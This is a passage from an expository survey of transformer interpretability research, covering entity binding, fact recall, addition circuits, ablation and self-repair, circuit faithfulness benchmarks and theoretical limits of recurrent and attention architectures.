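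The reflexive mechanism is useful because transformers process text from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "Ann" can't record anything about "pie" because "pie" comes later. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model therefore can't search for a name marked with "pie", and needs a pointer from "pie" back to "Ann". To check that this pointer isn't just the answer itself, the researchers patched in a pointer to "cod", a word missing from the original prompt, and the model didn't answer "cod". The same patch one layer later, when the model had already retrieved the word, did produce "cod".

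All three mechanisms contribute to the score of each candidate i:

score(i) = w_pos × bell(i, i_pos) + w_lex × [i = i_lex] + w_ref × [i = i_ref]

Here i_pos, i_lex and i_ref are the groups that each mechanism picks out, and "bell" is a bell curve around i_pos. A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In Gemma 2 2B, the curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Position alone explained about 20% of the model's answers for middle groups, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is identical. A model that always picks the group at i_pos scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all candidates equally.

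Feng and Steinhardt had found that shifting the names and countries to other positions in the text hardly affected the answers, which seems to contradict a positional mechanism. The two results are compatible if the label for the second pair means "second in the list" and stays in the vector when the vector moves. All three mechanisms may also work less well in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional information became nearly useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why models often fail to use information in the middle of long documents.

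### Recalling a fact

The link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the prompt. A link such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball has to come from the weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps for a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

1. Early MLPs add facts about the player at "Jordan", as in Nanda's account.
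2. Information about the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right fact from the vector at "Jordan".

Interfering with attention between chosen positions showed that information from the relation reaches the last position at a lower layer than information from the subject. Many of the attention heads that extract the attribute do more than copy it. Their weights encode links between subjects and their attributes, so the fact isn't stored in the MLPs alone.

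Other heads contribute without using the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats recall as a sum of separate contributions, including some from "relation heads". These heads attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports at once. Replacing the activations of the most important relation heads with those from prompts about other subjects didn't reduce performance on average. Relation heads explain why the top predictions often include wrong answers of the right kind, such as "football" for an athlete who plays another sport. Preliminary evidence suggests that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

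*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that identifying the layer where a fact enters the vector does not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to replace that fact with a new one. The usual way to locate a fact is to corrupt the subject, restore one layer's activation at a time, and see which one brings back the right answer. For a different kind of edit, the location found this way was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

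The residual stream makes this gap less surprising. Restoring an activation shows where information about the old fact is available. An edit only has to add a stronger signal for the new fact before the extraction heads read the vector, and edits at several layers may do that. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Combining two facts

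The Dallas prompt needs two such lookups. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped features with similar meanings and found these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals, which the team labelled "say a capital".
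3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.

To test the graph, the team inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not the Texas features. When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the prompt with something other than a capital. The two branches are therefore largely independent until they meet at "say Austin".

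The most direct test of the middle step replaced Texas with California. The team traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the model's features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't have produced this answer. Swaps with places other than US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activation, which suggests that the later steps are better suited to states than to other places.

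One successful swap can't show how often the model relies on this route rather than on its shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Gurnee and colleagues' lens swaps usually worked on prompts of this kind in newer Claude models, which is better evidence that the pattern is general. A model can have this mechanism and still fail, for instance if it works out the middle step too late.

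### Addition

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. At the equals sign, two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". In the other, which worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give the exact answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be wrong by up to four without changing the result.

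The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it was active in many texts that contain no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the team replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the feature does the same job outside arithmetic exercises.

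Lindsey and colleagues call the two paths heuristics. A stronger view is that models have no addition algorithm, only many partial rules that each cover some range or pattern of numbers. The model would then answer with the number that gets the most support from these rules. The rough estimate fits this description well, but the last-digit path fits less well because a complete table of digit pairs is an exact method for finding the last digit.

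A rival account says that networks add by rotation. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, summarise the evidence from small transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around after n, as hours do on a clock. These networks place each number a on a circle:

a → (cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n))

Here k determines how many times the numbers go around the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the network scores each possible answer c in proportion to

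cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The score is highest when c is the right answer. With n = 10 and k = 1, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, or 5. The answer 5 scores 1, but its neighbours 4 and 6 still score 0.81. With k = 3, the neighbours score −0.31, so a network that combines several values of k can separate the right answer from its neighbours more clearly.

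Chen and colleagues found that rotations also help with multiplication. In a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 165, the embeddings grouped numbers by the factors they share with 165. Within each of the larger groups, a few frequencies accounted for more than 94% of the variation. But these networks learned only multiplication, while a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else.

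The rotation and lookup accounts may describe the same computation. If Claude stored last digits on a circle, a dictionary trained to use few features at a time would probably split the circle into ten digits and the rotation into separate digit pairs, which would look like a table. Damaging the neurons behind the "6 + 9" entry could help tell the accounts apart. If Claude used a table, it should lose only that entry and still add 7 and 9 correctly, whereas damage to a shared rotation should affect many digit pairs.

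### Do tasks share parts?

| Task | Components, in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating text exactly | Previous-token heads, then token induction heads | Mostly early to middle layers, some late |
| Translating or paraphrasing words in the prompt | Concept induction heads | Early to middle layers |
| Learning a task from examples | Function-vector heads, then the layers that carry out the task | Heads slightly above induction heads on average |
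| Completing ABA or ABB | Symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads | Early, middle and late layers |
| Matching entities with attributes | Labels on both, then retrieval by position, name or pointer | Information for retrieval gathers at layers 16–18 in Gemma 2 2B |
| Recalling a fact | MLPs at the subject, then attention heads at the last position | Early layers, then higher ones |
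| Combining two facts | Texas and "say a capital" features, then "say Austin" features | Middle step before the answer |
| Adding two numbers | Operand features, lookup features, then sum features | Lookup before sum, both at the equals sign |

These rows come from different models, so similar depths don't show that two tasks use the same heads. Comparisons within one model are more informative. In Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with function-vector scores but only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. The heads that predict an A or B therefore seem to be largely the same ones that represent a task such as naming capitals, while ordinary copying apparently uses different heads.

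Function-vector heads may look more widely shared across tasks than they are, because Todd and colleagues selected the heads with the largest average effect over all tasks. A head that is essential for one task and irrelevant to the rest would rank low.

Lindsey and colleagues found clearer evidence of shared features when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the multilingual parts of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages. The team then replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. In each language, the model gave a synonym of "small" instead, though the new features needed about four times their normal activation. The model's addition features can also serve more than one purpose. In "(4 + 5) * 3", they promote "9" as an answer and also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate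 step towards 27.

A shared part may also help with one task and interfere with another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models labelled pairs of numbers and asked them to infer the rule behind the labels. Some label-sensitive heads supported the right answer, and others opposed it. In Pythia 410M, ablating the opposing heads raised accuracy on one family of rules from 54.6% to 61.4%. Ablating both groups together left the average preference for the right answer almost unchanged, so testing them only as a set would have made these heads look unimportant.

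Wang then tested the same groups of heads on other tasks. One group that opposed the right answer on a rule task supported it for antonyms and opposed it for capitals. Pythia 410M could barely do the rule task, where guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50% accuracy, so its opposing heads may have been following a wrong rule. That wouldn't explain why the same group helped with antonyms.

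## When a component is necessary in a trained model

Ablating components together can hide their effects, as it did in Pythia 410M. Ablating them one at a time can also hide their effects if another component can do the same job. Whether a component counts as necessary therefore depends on which other components are left intact, what replaces its output, and how much worse the model has to perform without it.

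For one trained network, one set of prompts and one measure of performance, the terms can be defined as follows:

- A component is necessary if the network fails the task when we replace that component's output and let everything else run.
- A set of components is sufficient if the network still does the task when we replace the outputs of everything outside the set.
- A component contributes if its normal output improves the answer, either in the full network or after we remove some other components.

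### Two heads that can each supply the answer

Suppose heads A and B both copy "Texas" from "Dallas" to the last position. A later MLP raises the logit of "Austin" by 4 if it receives one or both copies.

| Heads removed | Lead of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

The single deletions correctly show that neither head is necessary. But the pair is necessary, and each head contributes, because removing it after the other eliminates the whole lead. Either head is also sufficient together with the MLP. A researcher who removed every component that had seemed harmless to delete on its own would remove both heads and break the model.

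If the MLP needed both copies instead, deleting either head would lower performance by 4 points. The two effects would add up to 8 points, twice as much as performance can drop, so we can't treat the effect of a single deletion as that head's share of the total. Testing combinations of heads would solve both problems, but there are too many to test. Even GPT-2 small, with only 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs and 2^144 possible sets.

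### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a head adds 4, 5 and 9 to the right answer's logit on three equally common prompts. We measure the damage from ablating the head as the average absolute change in that logit.

| Replacement value | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Zero | (4 + 5 + 9) / 3 = 6 |
| The mean, 6 | (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2 |
| The value from one of the three prompts, picked at random | 20 / 9 = 2.2 |
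| The best constant, 5 | (1 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.7 |

If we call the head necessary when ablating it does more than 3 points of damage, it is necessary only under zero ablation. Zero ablation does the most damage because it also removes the 4 points that the head adds on every prompt.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) say that a replacement can do harm both by deleting information and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a vector from a prompt about Oakland removes information about Texas and adds information about California. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and none of those does less than the best constant.

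They tested this on GPT-2 small with a common benchmark task, in which the model must complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed a cup to" with "Ann". For the median head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using values from other prompts. This suggests that most of the damage in the usual ablations is spoofing. Using the mean can also do more damage than using zero. Salfati found that skipping the MLP in Mistral 7B's last layer raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the mean raised it by 4.51.

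The least harmful replacement isn't always the right one, because different replacements test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program needs one connection only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The connection is therefore necessary for computing the answer but not for telling inputs apart. Similarly, in the name task, zero ablation also tests the parts that make the model output a name at all. Using a mean over similar sentences preserves the information that the output should be a name, so it tests only the choice between names.

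### Later components that compensate

Heads A and B do the same job in every run, whereas some other components take over a job only after another component is removed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found such backups in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, that name's lead over the wrong name fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying it. They suspected that the backups developed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

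McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. For each of 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, they ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then measured every later layer's direct effect on the model's original top answer. In their examples, attention layer 20 raised that answer's logit more after an earlier attention layer was ablated, and some late MLPs that normally lower the logit lowered it less. When the ablated layer was one of the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

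Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up for the other 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the correct answer's logit rose after the ablation.

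Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final rescaling of the vector rather than from any head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Here r is the vector's size before the ablation divided by its size afterwards. With r = 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. But the rescaling also amplifies the logits of wrong answers. If the right answer led the runner-up by 3, the rescaling would add only 0.06 to that lead, so this part of self-repair matters much less when researchers measure leads instead of single logits.

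Because of self-repair, a low ablation score is weak evidence that a component does nothing, so reporting its direct effect as well is more informative. Holding later components fixed can also distinguish a permanent duplicate from a backup. Suppose we remove head A and hold B at its normal output. If the model still answers "Austin", B was supplying the information all along. If the model answers "Austin" only when B can respond freely, B is a backup and contributes nothing in the normal run.

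### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

The same problems affect whole circuits. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the name task. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "Tom", and a third group copies the remaining name. To test the circuit, the team defined F(X) as the average lead of the right name when the components in X run normally and all other heads output their means. With M for the whole model and C for the circuit, their three criteria are:

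- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of circuit components.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other circuit components such that removing v from "C without K" changes F a lot.

In the two-head example, a circuit with head A and the MLP is faithful because its lead is 4. But it isn't complete, because removing A reduces the circuit's lead to 0 and leaves the full model's lead at 4. A circuit with both heads passes all three tests. It is minimal because A matters once B is gone.

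The full model's average lead was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which Wang and colleagues report as 87% faithfulness. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is better, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed those tests. However, when the team searched for the most damaging sets, they found a gap of up to 3.09, almost the model's entire lead, so the larger circuit is also incomplete.

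### How much the scores depend on the method

Miller and colleagues retested this circuit with other reasonable methods. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness score substantially, in one version to well over 100%. Using values from other prompts as replacements, instead of means, lowered it. The score also depended on whether they averaged the leads before taking the ratio or averaged the ratios. If the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3, the ratio of the average leads is 140%, but the average of the two ratios is 200%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can look faithful on average because its errors cancel out.

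The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It replaces everything outside a circuit with values from a matched prompt, usually one with a different answer, and computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is a difference between two answers' logits and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 over those sizes, so 0 is perfect. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a later competition on the benchmark, which the last two rows include.

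| How the method scores connections | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each one separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Gradient estimate, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gradient estimate, matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Gradient estimate, unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
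| Whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

Most methods clearly beat random circuits, but a method that works almost perfectly on one model can do badly on another, even on the same task. Matched prompts have an advantage over means on this benchmark because its evaluation also uses matched prompts.

Patching each connection separately measures that connection's individual effect exactly, so the method's poor result on Qwen is surprising. It did even worse on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the connections and 0.5 is chance. The method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, which may explain some of the failure. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many, as with heads A and B.

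The benchmark's other score is the average of f, so higher is better. The best competition entry reached 2.43 on names in GPT-2 small, which means its circuits favor the right name far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits probably leave out heads that make the right answer less likely. They are useful for finding what helps the model but don't describe everything it does.

### Tests against random circuits

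*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the right circuit is known, and four from trained models: the name circuit, an induction circuit, one that predicts a later year than the one in the prompt, and one that completes Python documentation.

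The induction, Python, name and year circuits were all more faithful than random circuits, even much larger ones. The name and year circuits beat random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size. Three stricter tests asked whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether what remains after removing the circuit is unrelated to the model's performance, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. The compiled circuits passed all three. The induction circuit failed only the test of equal performance, the Python circuit passed only the test for unnecessary connections, and the name and year circuits failed all three.

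Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and half of the year circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. Wang and colleagues found that every head in the name circuit mattered, but they used a looser test of minimality. They keep a component if it matters after some others are removed, while Shi and colleagues reject a connection if removing it alone changes little. Two heads that duplicate each other would therefore pass the first test and fail the second. I prefer the looser test for explaining a model, because under the stricter one every duplicate counts as a mistake.

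Removing a circuit was also an unreliable test. For the name and year circuits, replacing every component in the model with values from matched prompts did less harm than replacing the circuit alone. This didn't happen when the components were replaced with zeros, so the result again depended on the choice of replacement.

### Many explanations for one small network

Better tests might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

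Testing every possible circuit revealed 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Reading each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, such as AND or OR, gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A match was perfect only if swapping those neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

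The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had only one reading. In a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

If passing these tests is enough to make an explanation the mechanism, then the XOR network has tens of thousands of mechanisms, many of which contradict each other. One could conclude that a network has no single, well-defined mechanism. The weights and activations are known exactly, so the dispute is only about which simplified description of them is right.

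The weakest step in this argument is assuming that the tests are strict enough. The 85 circuits had to be faithful but didn't have to be complete, so many of them may exist only because the network has redundant parts, like heads A and B. Requiring completeness would probably rule out many of these circuits, but it wouldn't obviously settle which algorithm the network uses, because both candidates had already passed the swapping test.

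Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also doubt that an extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Another reply is that explanations should generalise. XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few new cases for testing an explanation. A language model can receive endless new prompts, and two incompatible explanations should eventually predict different answers to one of them. Training on several tasks at once might also leave a network with less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, but it did not fall significantly further after four, and many explanations remained. They think generalisation may reduce the problem but probably won't remove it.

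The most modest reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the correct name too would cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but their incomplete explanation still led them to a correct prediction.

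On this view, the right explanation depends on its purpose. Knowing about head A is enough to predict that the model will answer "Austin", but preventing that answer also requires knowing about head B.

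## Which parts of the architecture a task requires

An ablation shows whether one trained network needs a component. A claim about architecture is broader, because it covers every network of a certain design, including those that nobody has trained. "Looking up a phone number in a long list requires attention" could mean three things:

- No network without attention can express the solution, whatever its weights are.
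- Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them with a realistic amount of data and computation.
- Today's models use attention for the task, although other models might do without it.

The claim that a task requires attention can mean that no network without attention can do the task, that no such network can learn it through training, or that existing models use attention to do it. Only a mathematical proof can establish the first claim, because nobody can test every setting of the weights, but a single network that does the task without attention would refute it. Evidence for the second claim comes from training networks without attention, though a failure might be due to the training method. Ablation and patching in existing models support only the third claim. The first claim implies the second, but the third implies neither, since a model that has attention will probably use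 it for lookups even if it could have learned another method.

### Copying with a fixed memory

The clearest proof of the first kind concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep only a state of fixed size:

s_i = u(s_(i−1), x_i)

Here x_i is the current token, s_i is the state after reading it, and u is the update rule. Recent recurrent designs include linear attention and state space models such as Mamba. A transformer instead keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text.

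Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no recurrent network of this kind can copy arbitrarily long strings. The proof only involves counting. There are D^L strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D, and a state of b bits has at most 2^b values. Once the network has read the string, everything it writes depends on that state, so it can write at most 2^b different strings. If all strings are equally likely, then

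error rate ≥ 1 − 2^b / D^L

For example, a network with a three-bit state has only eight possible states, but there are 16 strings of four binary digits, so it must get at least half of them wrong. More weights or a better update rule wouldn't help.

The limit may be high in practice. A state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and more if the tokens are ordinary text, which can be compressed. A transformer also needs enough memory to hold the string, but its memory grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that takes the last n tokens it wrote, finds them in the original string, and copies the token that follows. It can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n, which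 is less than 0.8% for 300 letters and n = 5.

Recurrent networks also had trouble where the counting argument doesn't apply. A string of 300 random letters contains only about 1,400 bits, but among models with about 160 million parameters, transformers learned to copy such strings from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent networks needed. Jelassi and colleagues also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size. These results support the second claim, that some solutions are hard to learn without attention.

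How hard it is for a recurrent network to look something up depends on the order of the prompt. When the item to look up came before the text, the network only had to remember that item and watch for it. With this order, recurrent networks trained on strings of up to 30 tokens performed the lookup perfectly on longer strings. They can therefore learn to look things up, provided they don't have to store the whole text first.

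### What additional layers make possible

A task with k steps doesn't always need k layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies chains of lookups within the prompt. Each lookup, or hop, finds the previous occurrence of a token and moves to the token that followed it, as an induction head does. In "b a e b c a b e b d e a", one hop from the last "a" leads to the "b" in seventh place, and a second hop leads from that "b" to "c".

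Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. So few layers are enough because the transformer processes all positions at the same time. After two layers, the vector at each position can contain the destination of one hop. In the next layer, attention can fetch the destination stored at that position, which makes two hops, and each further layer doubles the number again. Transformers trained on this task behaved as the formula predicts. They could do up to 4 hops with four layers, up to 8 with five, and up to 16 with six, which was the most tested.

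The claim that a transformer can't do the task with fewer layers is less secure. It rests on the conjecture that a network of computers, each with limited memory, needs roughly log N rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of half that size. The result also assumes that the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than k. Large models have vectors of thousands of numbers and dozens of heads, so the result has little bearing on chains of ten or twenty hops.

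The proof for recurrent networks doesn't rely on a conjecture. To follow k hops, a recurrent network needs either k layers or a width that grows in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text in tokens. But in a text of a million tokens, N/k⁶ is only 64 for five hops and less than 1 for 16, so the theorem rules out small recurrent networks only on extremely long texts.

State tracking is a different kind of sequential task. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and the model has to give their final order. Two successive shuffles amount to one combined shuffle, so a transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n tokens, where these brackets mean rounding up. The result covers every yes-or-no task that a machine with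 a fixed number of states could do while reading the text once. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.)

The construction uses an idealised transformer whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring positions and whose numerical precision increases slowly with the length of the text. The claim that no fixed number of layers works for every length depends on a standard conjecture about what fixed-depth circuits can compute. The same conjecture implies that widening the model is a poor substitute for adding layers, and that a number of written reasoning steps proportional to log n isn't enough either.

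Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers on a shuffling task with 60 possible orders and measured the longest sequence on which they were at least 95% accurate. The best models for each depth fitted the line

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, the length increases from about 23 tokens at 6 layers to about 310 at 24 layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven tokens. The number of layers therefore limits what transformers learn here as well as what they can express.

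A recurrent network with an unrestricted update rule could do the shuffling task at any length with one layer, because it only needs to store the current order, which is one of 60 and fits in six bits. Recurrence is therefore better suited to state tracking, and attention to copying.

A solution that fits into a realistic number of layers may still be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that 32 layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of 128. But for a network of n points, their construction adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt, which is over two million for 128 points. These theorems also don't show how language models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that Llama used more of its layers for harder problems.

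### Training with frozen or random attention

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tested what transformers can learn when some of their weights stay at their random starting values. One version had frozen query and key matrices, and another had frozen MLPs. In a third, called MixiT, attention combined earlier positions in fixed random proportions, regardless of the text. All rows of the table except the last give accuracy in percent.

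| Task | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Frozen MLPs | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100 | 97.0 | 100 | 11.2 |
| Up to 16 hops | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 48.6 |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.8 | 97.4 | – | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6 | 90.9 | – | 92.6 |
| Memorising random pairs | 100 | 69 | 19 | 67 |
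| Predicting web text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |

The attention pattern can still change during training when the query and key matrices are frozen at random values, because the attention scores also depend on the vectors that these matrices multiply. Training can change the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs until the frozen matrices give the right positions high scores. Dong and colleagues found that an induction head formed in this way. Retrieval therefore doesn't require trained query and key matrices, although they helped when the lists were long.

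With random mixing, retrieval accuracy was 11%, no better than picking a random value from the prompt, which would be right about 13% of the time. Addition and parentheses may have still worked because their inputs always had the same layout, with two ten-digit numbers or 40 brackets, so the MLPs could learn to undo one fixed mixture. For sentiment, it's often enough to know which words a review contains.

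The memorisation test used about 262,000 random pairs, more than the altered models could store. Freezing the MLPs reduced memorisation the most. This also halved the number of trainable parameters, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model stored only 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.98 for the full model. With frozen queries and keys, the model stored 2.25 bits per trainable parameter, so trained attention also helps with storage.

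Freezing the queries and keys leaves a gap of 0.11 nats on web text, which isn't negligible, although Dong and colleagues call the method competitive for language modelling. This gap is larger than the 0.064 nats between Kim's best two-stack design and an ordinary transformer. With random mixing, the gap is about nine times as large as with frozen queries and keys, so ordinary text clearly benefits from attention that depends on the input.

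In principle, even less training could be enough. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that a transformer with random weights can almost certainly reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads through the choice of its input embedding alone. The proof covers transformers without MLPs, and the random model must be extremely wide. With several heads per layer, the width in their construction grows as the number of heads raised to the power of the number of layers, a factor of about 9 trillion for the 12 heads and 12 layers of GPT-2 small. They also show that any method of reproducing the smaller model's attention patterns needs a width that grows exponentially with depth. Trained attention weights therefore aren't necessary in the first sense, but the proof gives no practical way to do without them.

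### Symbolic mechanisms without attention

Yang and colleagues found attention heads in Llama 3 70B that represent the roles A and B in patterns such as ABA. Li and Webb asked whether such mechanisms depend on the transformer architecture or on the training data. They trained small networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and the first two words of another, such as "oil pig oil hat key".

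They also tested whether a network represents the rule separately from the words. For each rule, they averaged the vectors at the example's third word over many prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages at that position in every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer the other rule requires. They measured it when the network first reached 95% accuracy.

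| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 words: 5% | 500 or more words: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words with only one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With only 200 training prompts, the networks failed on new prompts altogether. The last row is more informative because those networks were accurate on new prompts like those in training. When every word had only one role, they apparently learned which words were As and which were Bs. Networks with a small vocabulary then failed when a test reversed the roles. The comparison between two and ten rules is less clear because the two rules have three-word patterns and the ten have five-word patterns such as ABABA, so longer patterns may explain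 part of the increase.

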